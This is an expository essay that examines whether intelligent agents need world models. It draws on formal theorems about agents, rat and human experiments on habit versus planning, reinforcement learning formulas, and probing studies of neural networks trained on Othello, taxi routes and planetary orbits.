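If the agent can act at random, the questioner can recover *P* only if the agent's failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between stepping left and right would do at least half as well as the best agent on every either-or goal, but the questioner would learn nothing about the door from its choices. When the failure rate is below one half, the questioner can still recover *P*, but less precisely. With *P* = 0.7, *d* = 0.1 and goals of depth 51, the guaranteed error is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

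Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. The questioner can ask a perfect agent to choose between the door opening several times in a row and the door staying shut once. Our robot would choose three openings (0.7³ = 0.343) over one failure (0.3), but one failure over four openings (0.7⁴ = 0.240). From these two choices alone, the questioner can conclude that *P* lies between about 0.68 and 0.72.

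The result for hidden states applies even to an agent that can't see anything, which sounds paradoxical. A blind robot can wander at random until it happens to push the door ten times. This works as well as any other strategy because the goals have no time limit, but the robot still has to know *P* to choose the right first step. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so the robot could achieve one without ever finding out that it had. If the goals referred only to what the robot observed, and everything looked the same to it, it could be a perfect agent and know nothing about its surroundings. He adds that the result might also fail if taking longer were penalised.

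In these theorems the agent faces a single environment. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is placed in one of several environments without being told which. They prove that if two environments require different actions at the same place for the same goal, a nearly optimal agent's memory when it reaches that place must differ between the two environments.

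Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork, with one arm going up and the other down. In one version the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. Neural networks with no memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% that guessing would achieve, because they often failed to leave the fork before time ran out. Networks with some memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. A network that was given the version as an input always succeeded.

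They then trained a probe, a small model used to predict a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity. When a network first arrived at the fork, the probe could not predict which version the network was in, since nothing in the corridor reveals it. After the network had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for networks with a memory and 50% of the time for those without.

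Yamin and colleagues also prove that if a memory is good enough to estimate how well the agent would do on certain one-step goals, it contains enough information to recover the local effects of the agent's actions. In the grid world, a predictor using one network's memory got the next position at the fork wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result.

This work concerns the agent's internals, but an agent can easily satisfy the theorem about telling environments apart without drawing any conclusion about its controls. If it only recorded every move and its result, the record would differ between the two versions as soon as the agent had tried "up" or "down" once.

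### Encoding a model and using one

The method of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's policy, so it derives the same model from any two agents with the same policy, however they work inside. One of them could be a table that lists an action for every goal and history, similar to Block's lookup machine.

A table for all goals would be impossibly large. By Cifuentes's count, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has roughly 2¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹⁰, goals of depth 50 with just two alternatives. But the proof uses only a small selection of goals, and a table for those could fit on a phone. Suppose the questioner allows 25 tries at each action. There are 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 ways for an action to lead from one state to a different one, and each needs 25 either-or questions, so the table needs 47,500 entries for first steps. After its first step, the agent only has to keep returning to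 the right state and repeating the same action. Another 400 entries can cover how to get from any state to any other.

If the entries were correct, an agent following this table would achieve those goals as often as any agent could. The questioner could recover the probabilities from the table with the precision that the theorem guarantees. But the table contains no probabilities, only instructions such as "step left". Whoever filled it in had to know the probabilities or try the actions many times.

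Similarly, an astronomer could work out a good deal about the Moon's motion from a tide table listing a year of high tides at one harbour. In that sense, the table encodes facts about the Moon. But it has no entry for the Moon's position, and a sailor can look up this evening's tide without working out where the Moon is.

Richens and colleagues draw the same distinction. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Craik thought that people and animals do use their models, by trying out actions in them before they act. Brooks objected to machines that consult a stored description of the world. The theorem doesn't refute him on that point, because a machine could satisfy it without consulting such a description. It does refute the stronger idea that a machine could be good at all these goals with nothing in it that depends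 on how its world works.

This result is mostly good news for someone who thinks intelligence is only a matter of inputs and outputs. They can agree that a generally capable agent must have a world model, because any system with the right input-output mapping already encodes one, so a system that behaves perfectly could not lack it. The result also gives some support to Chen and colleagues, who treated having a world model as being able to predict what would happen if things were different. If an agent is good enough at the right goals, its choices implicitly contain many of these predictions, although the agent may have no way of stating them.

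For the same reason, the theorem can't support the view that the internal process matters. If a person and a lookup table had the same policy, they would encode the same model, so encoding a model can't be what makes one intelligent and the other not. A critic of the input-output view needs a stronger requirement, such as that the system's choices depend on stored information about how the world works.

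McDermott's program met a requirement like this before he optimised it, because one stored name for the dog influenced many replies. A robot could likewise store one number for the sticky door, the chance that a push opens it. Suppose the door gets stickier and that chance falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If the robot calculates its choices from the stored number, changing it to 0.4 will correct its choices for every goal that involves the door. A robot that looks up its choices in a table would need new entries for *k* = 4, 5 and 6 for the ten-push goals alone.

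A model's small size is a further reason to expect real agents to use one. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has only 2,000 probabilities but 10³⁰¹⁰ two-alternative goals. Storing the probabilities and working out each choice from them is a compact way to be good at all of those goals, and Wentworth's theorem shows that storing as little information as possible can require an agent to store probabilities. But real agents don't store the least information possible, and nobody has proved that every compact agent must work this way. Some might use shortcuts that succeed for most goals without representing the probabilities separately.

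An agent can also have a world model that its performance doesn't reveal. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might know its environment well but plan badly. Their method could then miss knowledge that a probe of the agent's internal activity might find.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by deliberately changing its internal information and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted, as they have done with some trained neural networks. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because assuming that an agent will adapt correctly to such changes already assumes that it has a causal model. The objection applies to anyone who assumes the result instead of testing it. If an experimenter changes the robot's stored value from 0.7 to 0.4 and the robot goes on choosing exactly as before, that is good evidence that the number plays no part in its choices.

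## How did experiments separate planning from habit in animals and people?

To find out whether animals plan or only repeat actions that were rewarded before, psychologists changed a rat's goal or its surroundings. In 1930 they could not change a value stored in the rat's brain and observe the effect on its choices.

The leading theory of the time explained learning by connections between stimuli and responses. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an action followed by a reward becomes more likely in the same situation. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe a favourite analogy for the theory, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensory signals to outgoing movements. On this theory, when a rat runs a maze it has learned, each junction sets off the turn that past rewards have connected to it, without the rat expecting food at the end.

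It follows that a rat exploring a maze without reward should not learn the way through. A rat trained to work for a food should also keep working after it has learned to dislike that food, at least until the work itself has led to a bad result. Experiments contradicted both predictions.

### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave hungry rats one run a day through a maze. One group found food at the end from the first day and steadily improved. Another never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 these rats did as well as the rats that had received food every day. If reward builds the connections, they should have started learning on day 11 and improved as gradually as the first group had.

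A single meal could hardly have taught the rats the right turn at every junction. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout during the ten days when the maze held no food, and that the food then gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and Tolman called the rats' knowledge of the layout a cognitive map.

Stimulus-response theorists had several answers. The rats may never have gone entirely without reward, since getting out of a maze is a small reward in itself. *Tell me why* uses this to explain why the rats that never found food still improved slightly. Ten days of small rewards might have built the right habits, with food then giving the rats a motive to perform them quickly. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that Clark Hull's version of the theory calculated behaviour from several quantities, including habit strength,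 drive and incentive. A sudden rise in incentive could therefore improve a rat's performance before its habits had changed.

Hull even had a substitute for expectation. UTEP's *Clark Hull* describes his "fractional anticipatory goal response", a small part of the response to food, such as a lick, that starts to occur earlier in the maze. The sensations it produces can then act as a stimulus for the next turn. Additions like these let stimulus-response theory explain much more. But incentive and anticipatory licks are also states of the rat that come between the maze and the movement, so the dispute was now about which internal states to accept.

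Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and complained that they still taught the episode as a simple defeat for behaviourism. Many stated that behavioural theories could not explain the results, or that Skinner was a stimulus-response theorist who thought learning required reward, and Jensen considers both statements wrong. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps*, argues that later readers distort Tolman's 1948 paper when they take it as a break with behaviourism.

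Faster running is weak evidence for a map. A map should also let an animal work out a shortcut it has never taken. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a long, indirect route, then blocked the route and offered them a fan of new paths. Of 53 rats, 19 (36%) chose the path that led most directly to where the food had been, and no more than nine chose any other single path. But there was a lamp behind the food, and the rats may have just headed for the light. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collected 47 such experiments from 13 published studies. Animals or people preferred the shortcut in only 17% of them. In 32% they favoured paths next to the old route, which suggests they were relying on habit. So there is fairly good evidence that rats learn about a maze before they have much reason to, but this test gives little support to the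 idea that they learn a map accurate enough for shortcuts.

### Spoiling the reward

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) tested whether rats would still press a lever for a food they had learned to avoid. Hungry rats first learned to press the lever for one food, such as sucrose pellets, and also received another food without having to work for it. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, those that had learned to avoid the food they used to work for pressed less than the others.

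The lever had to deliver nothing, because the pellets' unpleasant taste could have weakened the habit directly. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked, so to press less, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets now taste bad.

The effect also works in the other direction. Dolan and Dayan describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those trained with the salt solution pressed more than those trained with water, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. They had learned that the drink was salty before they needed salt.

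In a version with human volunteers, each person learned two actions, each of which earned a different food, then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it. Afterwards they chose the action for that food less often, but not the other action. A general loss of motivation would have affected both. This makes it less plausible that illness simply lowers the incentive to do anything in the box, as a defender of Hull might argue.

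After enough practice, habit may replace planning. In studies summarised by *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, rats with moderate training stopped working for a spoiled food, while rats with much more training kept pressing the lever. Another experiment found the same difference between people with a little training and people with a lot. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) showed in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* that this change isn't inevitable. According to Dolan and Dayan, habits form most readily when there is just one action and one reward, and when the reward depends partly on how much time has passed. Two rats might therefore press a lever at the same rate, one from planning and the other from habit, and an observer could tell which was which only by spoiling the food.

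### Two ways to value an action

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn to choose rewarding actions, provides exact versions of habit and planning. The habit version, called model-free, stores a value for each action and adjusts it after every reward. The planning version, called model-based, stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when it has to choose.

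| | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A value for each action | The probability that each action leads to each state, and the value of each state |
| Formula | New *Q*(*a*) = old *Q*(*a*) + *α* × (*r* − old *Q*(*a*)) | *Q*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*, given *a*) × *V*(*s*), summed over every state *s* |
| When it does the work | After a reward | Before a choice |

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, and *r* is the reward that followed. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much one result changes the stored value. *P*(*s*, given *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the value of the best option available there.

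Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, call reinforcement learning a behaviourist system that leaves out internal structure. This fairly describes the model-free formula, which is close to Thorndike's law, but reinforcement learning also includes the model-based formula, which is much closer to Tolman's ideas.

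Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the two formulas often favour different choices. A player first chooses between two options, A and B, and then sees a pink or a blue screen. A leads to pink 70% of the time and blue 30%, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, which may pay money. Their chances of paying drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

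Suppose that every option currently has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The player chooses A, which unusually leads to blue, picks an option there and wins, which counts as a reward of 1. The value of that blue option rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, whichever strategy the player uses for the first choice. The strategies differ over what to do next:

- **Model-free:** A was followed by a reward, so its value also rises to 0.75. B stays at 0.5, and the player should choose A again.
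- **Model-based:** A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The player should switch to B, which is the better way of getting back to blue.

If A had led to pink as usual and the player had won there, both strategies would have favoured A. So the rare transitions are what separate them:

| What happened last time | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
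| Common transition, win | Repeat the first choice | Repeat it |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat it | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat it |

Seventeen people each played 201 rounds, and as a group their choices matched neither strategy alone. They repeated a first choice more often after a win, as the model-free strategy predicts, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as the model-based strategy predicts. The effect of winning was clear in 14 people and the effect of the transition in 10, including 7 who showed both.

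Daw and colleagues then fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. With those weights, the player in the example would value A at about 0.68 and B at about 0.57 after the rare win, and would tend to stay with A. After a common win, the values would be about 0.72 and 0.53, so the player would be more likely to stay with A.

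Daw and colleagues scanned the players' brains during the game. Earlier work had linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to the difference between the reward received and the stored value, the term in brackets in the model-free formula. The scans showed that this activity reflected both strategies, not just the model-free one as the researchers had expected. People whose choices were more model-based had more model-based activity there. One explanation they suggest is that the brain uses its model to train its habits, so that it can later repeat the results of planning without planning again.

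Dolan and Dayan describe other studies in which people relied much more on the model-free strategy when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time, and became more model-based after taking L-DOPA, a drug that boosts dopamine in the brain. It makes sense that distraction would interfere more with calculating a value than with retrieving a stored one.

### Storing predictions instead of values

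There is a third possibility between a stored value and a fresh calculation. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, in which a system stores how often it can expect to visit each state from wherever it is now, usually counting later visits for less. It finds the value of a state by multiplying the expected visits by the current rewards:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′), summed over every state *s*′

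*M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected number of visits to *s*′ after starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*′) is the reward available at *s*′. The system takes future states into account without working through the steps that lead to them.

Suppose a rat can leave a room by two doors. The left door opens into a hall that leads to box 1, which holds ten pellets, and the right door opens into a hall that leads to box 2, which holds two. After the rat has learned to go left, an experimenter might swap the food and place the rat directly in each box so that it learns how much food is there now. Or the experimenter might leave the food alone but swap the halls' exits, so that the left hall leads to box 2 and the right hall to box 1, and place the rat in each hall so that it learns where the hall now leads. In both cases the right door is now better, but the rat hasn't gone through either door since the change.

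| Strategy | What it stores about the left door | Choice after the food is swapped | Choice after the exits are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | It is worth ten pellets | Left | Left |
| Successor representation | It leads to one visit to box 1 and none to box 2 | Right | Left |
| Model-based | It leads to the left hall, which leads to box 1 | Right | Right |

When the food moves, the successor representation gives the left door a value of 1 × 2 + 0 × 10 = 2 pellets and the right door a value of 10, so the rat goes right. When the exits change, the rat's stored prediction for the left door is out of date, so it goes the wrong way until it has made the whole journey again.

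This makes the earlier experiments harder to interpret. Finding food in a maze, or falling ill after eating pellets, changes what an outcome is worth but not which actions lead to it, so a rat with a successor representation could behave as the rats in both experiments did. The same problem affects a later experiment with people. In *States versus Rewards* (2010), Gläscher, Daw and colleagues taught people where each choice led before telling them what the destinations were worth. People chose sensibly from the start, which stored values could not explain but stored predictions could. In the two-step task, a successor representation would store the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and get the same values as the model-based strategy, 0.575 for A and 0.675 for B.

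Changing the routes is a better test of planning. Dolan and Dayan describe a maze of rooms joined by one-way doors, in which any door might reverse direction at each step, so stored predictions would quickly go out of date. A model-based strategy fitted people's choices better than a model-free one, though this comparison alone doesn't rule out a strategy in between.

Recordings from rats provide more direct evidence of working through the steps. Rats often pause at a junction and look back and forth, and those that do this more tend to learn better. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, are each normally active when the rat is in a particular place. At a junction, activity can sweep through the cells for places ahead, as if the rat were trying out a route, and these sweeps correlate with the route it then takes.

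### Does the two-step task measure planning?

The two-step task has problems even as a way of telling model-based from model-free choice. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning earns no more money in the original task than the model-free strategy. A player who can plan therefore has no financial reason to do so, and a low planning score may not mean a low ability to plan.

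The expected pattern of choices also depends on the details of the task, as *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* warns researchers who modify it. Daw and colleagues told their players that the transition probabilities would never change. In the mouse version described in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the probabilities do change, so a planner has to update them too. Suppose a planner in the earlier example takes the unexpected blue screen as a sign that the probabilities have changed, and now thinks A leads to blue 60% of the time and B 40%. A is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, and B is worth 0.6, so the planner should repeat A after a rare win, just as a model-free player would.

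*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the possibility that choices that look model-free may also come from people storing whole sequences of actions. Someone who wins after choosing A and then a certain blue option might repeat both choices as a unit, without valuing A by itself any more than before.

A short list of rules can also produce choices that look like planning. Four rules are enough to produce the whole model-based column in the table above: after a win on blue choose B, after a win on pink choose A, after a loss on blue choose A, and after a loss on pink choose B. Someone who learned these rules through practice could follow them without thinking about where A and B lead. The rules use only the last round, so they would not reproduce the effects of earlier rounds, but a longer list could.

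A defender of the input-output view can describe every experiment as a mapping from inputs to outputs, because the inputs can include an animal's whole history. For example, the mapping can link ten days of wandering a maze and one meal there to a fast run, and illness after eating pellets to less lever pressing. No behavioural result could rule out such a mapping, because the defender can add each result to it.

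But such a mapping doesn't explain the results, just as Ben's mapping doesn't explain why he said 7. Hypotheses about what the animal stores are more useful because they predict the outcome of a new experiment. An animal that stores only the values of its actions will keep pressing for a spoiled food, while one that stores what its actions lead to will press less. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that animals have only habits. They are not strong evidence against behaviourism about intelligence, because a behaviourist can count a sensible response to a spoiled food as part of the right behaviour.

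Psychologists can also test their explanations by studying the effects of brain damage. In rats, damage to the outer part of the upper striatum prevents habits from taking over, so even after long training the rats still adjust their behaviour when a food loses its value. Damage to the inner part has the opposite effect, and habits appear early. Two processes in partly separate circuits would explain why each can fail without the other. No one could have predicted these effects from a list of what healthy rats do in every situation.

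## Do neural networks learn models of the world?

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in a neural network, change any part of it and run the same input again, which Tolman could not do with his rats. This lets them test whether a network contains a model of its world and uses it, instead of inferring this from behaviour alone.

They do not all mean the same thing by "world model", a term whose meaning Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls "surprisingly ambiguous". Three uses are common:

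- A record of how things stand now, such as which squares of a board hold a black disc.
- A predictor of what comes next, often given a particular action.
- A generated world, such as a video that responds as a user moves about in it.

A system can have one of these without the others. A photograph of a chessboard, for example, records the position but predicts nothing. Whichever meaning we choose, we can put three tests to a network:

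1. A probe can read the information from the network's internal activity.
2. If researchers intervene, by changing that information on purpose, the network's behaviour changes as they predicted.
3. The information is coherent enough to support tasks that the network did not train on.

### A network that tracks a board game

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made these tests popular with *Emergent World Representations*, in which they trained a network, tiny by today's standards, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

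The network saw only such lists, from 20 million games of random legal moves, and learned to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that start with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

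They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. For the second test, they altered the network's activity until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They compared the network's next predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if the intervention had done nothing. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, for which the network could not have memorised the right moves. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

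In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) retell Li's comparison with a crow that listens to people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players find two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

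Li's team had to use a small neural network as their probe. A linear probe, which only adds up the network's activity with different weights, was wrong about at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it is trained to tell whether a piece belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. These probes were right about up to 99.6% of squares.

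The change matters because the same rule decides which moves are legal for both players, so a network that records discs as "mine" and "yours" can use one procedure for both. A probe for "black" then has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, and a weighted sum can't express that either-or condition. Nanda and colleagues could also change how the network represented a square by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" pattern to its activity, which was as effective as the earlier, more complicated method.

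The finding holds for more than one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### Does the probe supply the structure?

The probe, not the network, may be working out the board position. The moves determine the board, so any network that preserves the list of moves also preserves the information needed to reconstruct it. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the position from the moves, as a player can from a score sheet.

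Li and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random connections. That probe was wrong about at least 25% of squares, so it could not work out the board accurately unless the network had been trained. The probe's own calculation is even less likely to explain Nanda's result, because a weighted sum can calculate very little.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a subtler version of the worry. A climate model may have no variable for the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, yet a program could find the jet stream in the model's numbers. We would not say that the model therefore understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network stores the board in a simple form, with the patterns for neighbouring squares close together, and uses this information to choose moves.

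The second of these replies is the weakest. Li and colleagues also found a jumbled version of the grid when they probed the random network, so, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, the method itself may produce some of the apparent structure. The interventions are much better evidence, because if the board existed only in the probe's calculations, changing it would not give the network a new set of legal moves.

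The interventions do not show that the network always relies on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it sometimes settled on the legal moves before it had finished computing the board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Yet changing the internal board still changed the network's predictions then, which suggests that it used both methods.

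A record of the board is also only part of a world model in Craik's sense, because such a model would let the network try out moves and predict where they lead. The Othello network passes the first two tests convincingly, but neither test measures how useful the network's information about the board would be for a different task.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested coherence with directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". One network learned from shortest routes and another from random wanderings.

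By the usual standards, the network trained on shortest routes had learned the map. It found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a probe could read its current intersection with 91% accuracy.

Those standards can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because the columns take a long time to fill. We have to look many moves ahead to find out whether a program tracks how full each column is.

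They therefore compared whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the network should accept the same onward routes after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored only 10% on this test, and the one trained on random wanderings scored 50%. The map the researchers drew from the second network's directions contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors could not explain this, because adding them to the true map at the same rate produced a much better drawing.

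Finally, they introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones. A route to the destination always remained.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes after training on shortest routes | Valid routes after training on random wanderings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The second row suggests that the first network seldom recovered from even one wrong turn. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only about a third of trips would include any detour, and about the same share of trips failed.

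The variety of the training examples seems to matter more than their number, because nearly shortest routes rarely show a network how to get back on course after a detour. The network trained on random wanderings was also larger and had far more examples, which might explain its advantage. But a third network of the same larger size, trained on 31 million nearly shortest routes, still completed only 3% of trips when the chance of a detour was 10%.

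Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested Li's Othello networks. The network trained on random games passed the coherence tests and played almost perfectly after forced changes of move. A second network, which Li's team had trained on championship games, did badly on both. The original finding therefore held for the better-known network, trained on random games, but does not extend to every network that plays legal Othello.

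These coherence tests use only outputs, so a behaviourist can count the taxi network's failures as failures of behaviour. The internal evidence adds a warning that the probe's success in reading position from the network did not mean the network had a usable map.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network might predict almost perfectly and still miss the law behind what it predicts. The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so he could predict their paths without knowing what caused them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, the same force that makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only on orbits would learn the law of gravity as Newton described it.

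The researchers trained a neural network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were almost exact. Then they trained it further on a small sample of the true forces on the planets, to see how it would fill in the rest. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers looked for the formula that best fitted the network's answers in five different samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not involve distance.

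The force on a planet depends on its mass, which can barely be inferred from its path, so the researchers gave the network two true force values from each test orbit. Within one orbit the masses stay the same and only the distance changes, so those values should have been enough to work out the force elsewhere in the orbit. A simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

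The same researchers used a similar method on Othello, giving copies of several networks small new tasks to see how they would generalise. When one network learned to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept enough information about the board for its original task, but not necessarily more.

The Othello results are less negative than the orbit results. After further training, a network already trained on Othello games correctly identified which colour held more squares 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network of the same design without the earlier training. The first network did no better than the second when the researchers attached arbitrary labels to boards, but learning Othello would not help with that task.

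Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than two words picked at random. The network had to learn from examples which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

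Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the positions during training so that the networks learned to correct their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. They probed for two kinds of information, and measured how well a linear probe could read each on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
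|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. With two, it doesn't have enough points to do this easily. It has to work out how the path will bend, using something like this rule:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

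Suppose a body moves along a line from 8 to 10 in one step. If no force acted on it, it would reach 12 in the next step. If gravity pulls it back by 0.1, it reaches 11.9. Beyond simple arithmetic, the network only has to work out the effect of the force.

The 2025 failure was real, but it does not show that such networks can't represent forces. The networks with the longer context also made more accurate predictions. Training a network to predict orbits gives Newton's method no advantage over Kepler's unless something in the network's design or tasks favours it. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to cope better with situations unlike those they were trained on. That is plausible, since forces apply to much more than orbits, but their evidence comes from probes, not from testing the networks in such situations.

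The evidence about large language models is older and more limited. In the 2024 taxi paper, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 21% on that test. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other moments were poor. All three models could have recited Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the companies have since replaced all three models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

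### One model or many shortcuts?

Many researchers describe the disputed networks as bundles of shortcuts, or "heuristics", which are separate rules that each work in a limited range of cases. A person with only shortcuts might know that a left turn usually follows Broadway on the way to the station, and get lost when it doesn't, while a person with a street map can use the same map to handle any detour.

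A network can follow a patchwork of narrow rules and still have something that works as a model. Beckmann and Queloz cite work that found many such rules inside the Othello network, such as one that updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 with particular neighbours occupied. These rules help to produce the network's record of the board, and the interventions showed that the network can use this record to choose moves.

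For this reason, Beckmann and Queloz reject a single yes-or-no question about whether language models understand. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.
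- **Understanding of the state of the world** connects things into facts, and keeps those facts up to date if they change. The Othello network's record of the board is their main example.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them.

Their example of the third level is a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112. So 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training examples, much as Ann relied on her card, and got most new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers found that it had learned to represent each number as a rotation around a circle. It added two numbers by combining their rotations, so totals above 112 wrapped around automatically.

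This is good evidence that training can turn a table into a procedure. It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, it got 95 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit was 5. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality, working side by side. Researchers have found models with a working mechanism for checking whether an argument is logically valid, but worse mechanisms overrode it when the argument's premises sounded absurd. Good answers alone may not show which mechanism produced them, so Beckmann and Queloz think we should trust a language model's understanding less than a person's.

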